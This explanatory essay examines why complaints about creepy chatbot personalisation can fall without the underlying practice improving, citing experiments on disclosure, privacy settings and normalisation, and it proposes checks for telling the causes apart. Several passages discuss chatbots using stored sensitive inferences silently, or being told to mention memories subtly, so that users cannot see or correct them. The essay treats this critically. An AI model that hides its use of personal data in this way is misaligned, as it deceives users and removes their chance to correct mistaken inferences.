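Disclosure doesn't change the practice itself, so it reduces risk only if it changes what someone does. A user might share less or be less easily persuaded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports an experiment in which people were less easily persuaded when they learned that a chatbot intended to persuade them. A company also can't rely on users to remember what it disclosed. In the same experiment, 29.5% of the 509 people who had seen no label later said they had seen one.

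Disclosure can also make people more uneasy. In *Technically feasible, ethically questionable?*, Krause and Groeppel-Klein studied reactions to ads that seem to draw on conversations a phone has overheard. In one experiment, 480 people imagined discussing a kitchen appliance in a café and later seeing an ad for an oven. Some also saw an infographic explaining how phones can listen to conversations and tailor ads to them. Those who saw the infographic found the situation creepier than those who did not, and this unease went with a worse opinion of the ad and fewer clicks.

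This doesn't fit the ambiguous-threat account well, because the infographic made the ad's source clearer. Perhaps people who hadn't seen it could dismiss the ad as a coincidence, while those who had began to wonder what else their phone had heard. The experiment didn't test this explanation. The researchers also excluded people who misremembered whether they had seen the infographic, leaving 209 who had seen it and 271 who had not, so the two groups may have differed in other ways too.

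In a laboratory experiment by the same researchers, 83 people helped choose a cooling fan, either by tapping on a tablet or by speaking. An ad for the chosen type of fan then appeared in an online newspaper. Average creepiness ratings were almost the same in both groups (2.60 and 2.70 out of 7). But among those who had spoken, people who realized that the ad came from the conversation averaged 3.50, compared with 2.02 for those who didn't. The researchers had treated them all the same way, though the people who noticed may have been more suspicious to begin with.

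Earlier research on ads found that disclosure could slightly increase clicks when it described a practice people accepted, such as using their activity on the same website. So the effect of disclosure on unease probably depends on what it reveals. If complaints rise after a company honestly explains what it does, users may be reacting to a problem that already existed but that they couldn't see before.

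### Giving users control

*Still Creepy After All These Years* (Seberger, Shklovski and colleagues, 2022) tested privacy settings as part of a study of why people keep using apps they find creepy. The researchers recruited 751 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person read one of seven descriptions of Remember Music, an invented app that identifies songs through a phone's microphone and shows personalized ads.

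In the basic version, nothing else happened. In the others, the app did one of three further things:

- It used the person's location without their knowledge.
- It displayed their listening history, including graphic images, on their social media profile.
- It recommended a concert by an artist they had talked about but never searched for in the app.

Each of these came in two versions, one with a relevant setting and one without.

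The setting lowered average discomfort from 4.83 to 4.49 in the location version, a borderline result, and from 5.02 to 4.19 in the social media version. It made no significant difference in the concert version, where it stopped the recommendations but not the data collection behind them. People may have noticed that the collection would continue, but the three versions differed in too many ways to be sure that this explains the result.

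People who could turn off location use were also more willing to keep using the app (4.77, compared with 4.34). Seberger and colleagues found that this link disappeared once they accounted for other factors, including discomfort and how well people thought they understood the app. They conclude that control matters less than designers assume. But the setting had changed both discomfort and perceived understanding, so it may have affected willingness through those changes.

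Control can also increase risk. Seberger and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Laura Brandimarte and others on the "control paradox", the tendency to take more risks with privacy when one feels in control. Interviews in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) suggest how this might happen with AI companions. Some users deleted conversations to shape what the companion "knew" about them, and some felt more in control. But one user assumed the provider kept a copy of what they said. As they grew comfortable, several users shared more than they had intended. The interviews can't show that being able to delete conversations caused this, since friendliness and a sense of closeness also encouraged people to open up.

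A control may also fail. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), Google's white paper on personalization in its Gemini chatbot, acknowledges that the model sometimes fails to apply corrections. For example, a user might say they don't usually eat steak and still get a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Users in Monteiro and colleagues' study had asked to correct some inferences and restrict the use of others, but either kind of control reduces risk only if it works.

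### Hiding the cue

Some controls affect only what the chatbot mentions. OpenAI says that choosing "Don't mention this again" in ChatGPT's memory summary reduces future references to a piece of information but doesn't delete the original source. That may suit someone tired of hearing about something true, but it leaves incorrect information stored.

A user may also want a chatbot to stop using a memory without deleting it. One participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025) suggested a setting that would temporarily block certain conversations, because people may be more willing to revisit them as their emotions change. While the block is on, the chatbot should not use the memory to shape its answers, even without mentioning it.

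*Before Bringing It Up* treats permission to keep information, to use it, and to mention it as separate. It proposes that a companion choose between ignoring a memory, letting it shape a reply silently, mentioning it, and asking first. Silent use isn't always sneaky. One interviewee liked it when a role-play character repeated a familiar gesture, putting her hand in his pocket, without saying that he remembered it. But the paper says some information should be off limits even for silent use.

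The paper's evidence that this procedure works is preliminary. The researchers turned it into a prompt and compared replies from five models with and without it. No users judged the replies, but two AI judges preferred those that used the procedure, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points over 400 pairs.

The role-play user could recognize the gesture because she remembered the earlier scene, but Alice doesn't know about the note on her health. The phrase "given your health" caused the complaint, but it also let her catch the mistake. If the chatbot used the note silently, the inference would be more hidden, and she would have no chance to reply that she had only had a fever.

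Google's published guidance favors showing the cue. Woodward (2026) writes in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that Gemini will try to reference or explain the information it used from connected apps, so that users can verify it. If it doesn't, users can ask for more information. Google also says Gemini aims to avoid proactive assumptions about sensitive data such as health. This is better than a rule against mentioning health, which a chatbot could follow while still basing its advice on an assumption.

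Neither Google's approach nor ChatGPT's list of sources guarantees that users will see everything. A provider could also tell a chatbot to include memories subtly, as Google DeepMind's researchers did.

Companies can also soothe people without changing anything about the data they hold. McCombs School of Business' *Digital Targeting Creeps Out Customers* describes three studies of personalized ads, with 1,800 participants, by Wayne Hoyer and colleagues. In the last study, the researchers tried several remedies, including transparency, discounts, charitable donations and pictures of kittens. Kittens and offers of money helped somewhat, but even the best remedies did little to restore people's willingness to buy.

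### Getting used to it

Complaints can also fall when the company changes nothing, because unease can fade as a practice becomes familiar. This is called normalization. Hoyer thinks creepiness may decline this way as people get used to personalization and become more accepting of AI.

Seberger and colleagues argue that people still feel uneasy but have come to see unease as a normal part of using apps. In the concert version of their study, people rated the app significantly creepier than in the basic version, but were not significantly less willing to keep using it. Within that version, people's unease was not significantly linked to whether they intended to continue. People were more willing to continue if they thought the app's use of data was realistic or believed they understood it.

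In the location and social media versions, greater discomfort did go with less willingness to continue. So people may be most likely to put up with unease when they can't tell exactly what an app is doing, which is also when a specific complaint would be hardest to write.

The study is weak evidence that participants had grown used to practices like these. They answered once, about an invented app, and Seberger and colleagues acknowledge that normalization happens over long periods. Someone may call a practice realistic because they have seen it many times or because they read about it last week. To observe unease fading, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years.

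People can also stay silent for several reasons. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports that some people with AI partners had little concern about privacy. Some of them trusted the company, while others thought a violation was unlikely. One had some worries but accepted disclosure as unavoidable because so much personal information was already public. All of these people would be unlikely to complain, even though only some of them were reassured.

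### Small losses of privacy

In their 2023 law review article *Privacy Nicks*, Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan argue that getting used to surveillance eventually changes the rules as well as how people feel about it. They define a "nick" as a use of technology that makes people's information more widely known or used but carries little risk of immediate harm. Doorbell cameras are one source. A "chop" carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk of harm.

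Laws tend to target large privacy intrusions ("chops"), so small ones ("nicks") accumulate. People get used to each nick and come to expect less privacy. Courts and lawmakers then use those lowered expectations to decide what counts as a violation, which makes the next intrusion easier to justify. Hartzog and colleagues note that facial recognition was once the stuff of dystopian science fiction, and people now use it to unlock their phones and board flights.

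They also blame the law for treating consent as a waiver and for examining each loss separately. A person may reasonably accept each of a hundred small intrusions and still object to the total. They recommend that lawmakers regulate the design of technology, pay more attention to effects on groups, and ban some practices outright.

If they are right, a company can't rely entirely on current expectations when it checks for a broken norm. Companies can influence what people find creepy, as Richards also warns. A practice that broke users' expectations in March might fit them by December only because the company kept doing it.

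The legal scholar Orin Kerr is more optimistic about how courts respond, at least to the police. He argues that when a new technology greatly expands police power, courts strengthen constitutional protection to restore the earlier balance. The US Supreme Court did something like this in 2018, when it extended protection to mobile phone location records. Hartzog and colleagues say such an adjustment is impossible under current surveillance frameworks. That seems too strong given the 2018 ruling, but the ruling is a single case about the police, so it offers little reassurance about companies.

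### When the unease was mistaken

Unease can also fade because people learn that they had less to fear than they thought. When American phone companies introduced caller ID around 1990, critics objected that it would reveal callers' numbers without consent. Many people now value it for helping them avoid unwanted calls, and they are more suspicious of callers who hide their numbers. Some of the early unease probably came from considering the caller's privacy but not that of the person answering.

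But the critics were partly right. Someone calling from a shelter could have good reason to hide their number. American regulators required phone companies to let callers block their numbers, so the practice changed as well as people's feelings. If regulators had dismissed the objections as fear of something new, callers might not have got that protection.

It can be hard to know which objections will look mistaken later while norms are unsettled. In *A Theory of Creepy*, Tene and Polonetsky say it may seem responsible to check the driving record of a nanny who drives your child to school, but they ask whether it is acceptable to check the records of the other parents in the car pool. They think feelings of creepiness are too subjective for companies to turn directly into policy. They recommend more transparency, access to information in a usable form, and attention to context.

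For Alice, this would mean telling her about the note, letting her read it in plain language, and not using it where she wouldn't expect it. The first two steps could well increase complaints initially. They would also let users find out whether their worries were mistaken, which they can't do if the company just waits for them to stop complaining.

### From 60 complaints to 10

In the earlier invented example, 200 of 10,000 chats broke a norm, and users reported 60 of those 200. Suppose the company then tells its chatbot to stop mentioning health. In the next 10,000 chats, 200 still break a norm, but users report only 10 of them.

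The number of unreported violations has risen from 140 to 190. Someone who assumed that users still report 30% of violations would estimate only about 33 in total. If false alarms also fell to a sixth, from 294 to 49, the share of complaints that were true would still be 17%. The company could investigate every complaint and see no sign that it was missing more violations.

At the earlier cost of $100 per false alarm, the company would save $24,500. A miss costs 20 times as much, so the 50 additional misses would cost $100,000. The company would be worse off even though its complaint figures looked better.

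A fall in complaints can have at least four explanations, and three checks help to tell them apart:

| Why complaints fell | Violations found in a random sample of chats | Complaints from new users | Reaction of long-time users who are shown the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company fixed the practice | Fall | Fall | Little left to object to |
| Users learned that their worry was mistaken | Few before and after | Continue until they learn the same thing | Mostly accept it |
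| Users got used to the practice | Stay the same | Continue | Some object again |
| The company hid the cue | Stay the same | Fall | Many object |

The company should first check whether the practice changed. In a random sample of 1,000 chats, it would expect to find about 20 violations if there were still 200 in total, but only about three if there were 33. It should use the same written criteria before and after, because reviewers can get used to a practice too. To read fewer private conversations, it could first search the saved notes for health details.

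The second check is whether new users still object. Suppose 20 of the 200 violations were in new users' chats. If long-time users had got used to the practice, new users might report 6 of their 20 violations and long-time users 4 of their 180. If the company had hidden the cue, both groups would report about 5% of their violations, which is 1 for new users and 9 for long-time users. These numbers are small, so the company would need several months of data. It should also look at cancellations, since the users who minded most may have left. People who are new to this chatbot may already be used to others that do the same thing.

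The third check is to show people what the system does and ask whether they object. Reitinger and colleagues studied 200 people decades after online tracking began, and more than 80% agreed that at least one of the extension's displays was creepy. This suggests that people had not fully accepted tracking. However, the team deliberately chose provocative displays, and no more than 66% of participants found any single one creepy.

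A company should show users the practice more plainly, for example by displaying the saved note beside the reply it affected. Besides asking whether the practice is creepy, it should ask users whether they would turn it off if they lost nothing by doing so, and why. The second question is more useful because an explanation of the practice can itself cause unease, and users who are resigned to it may say they no longer care.
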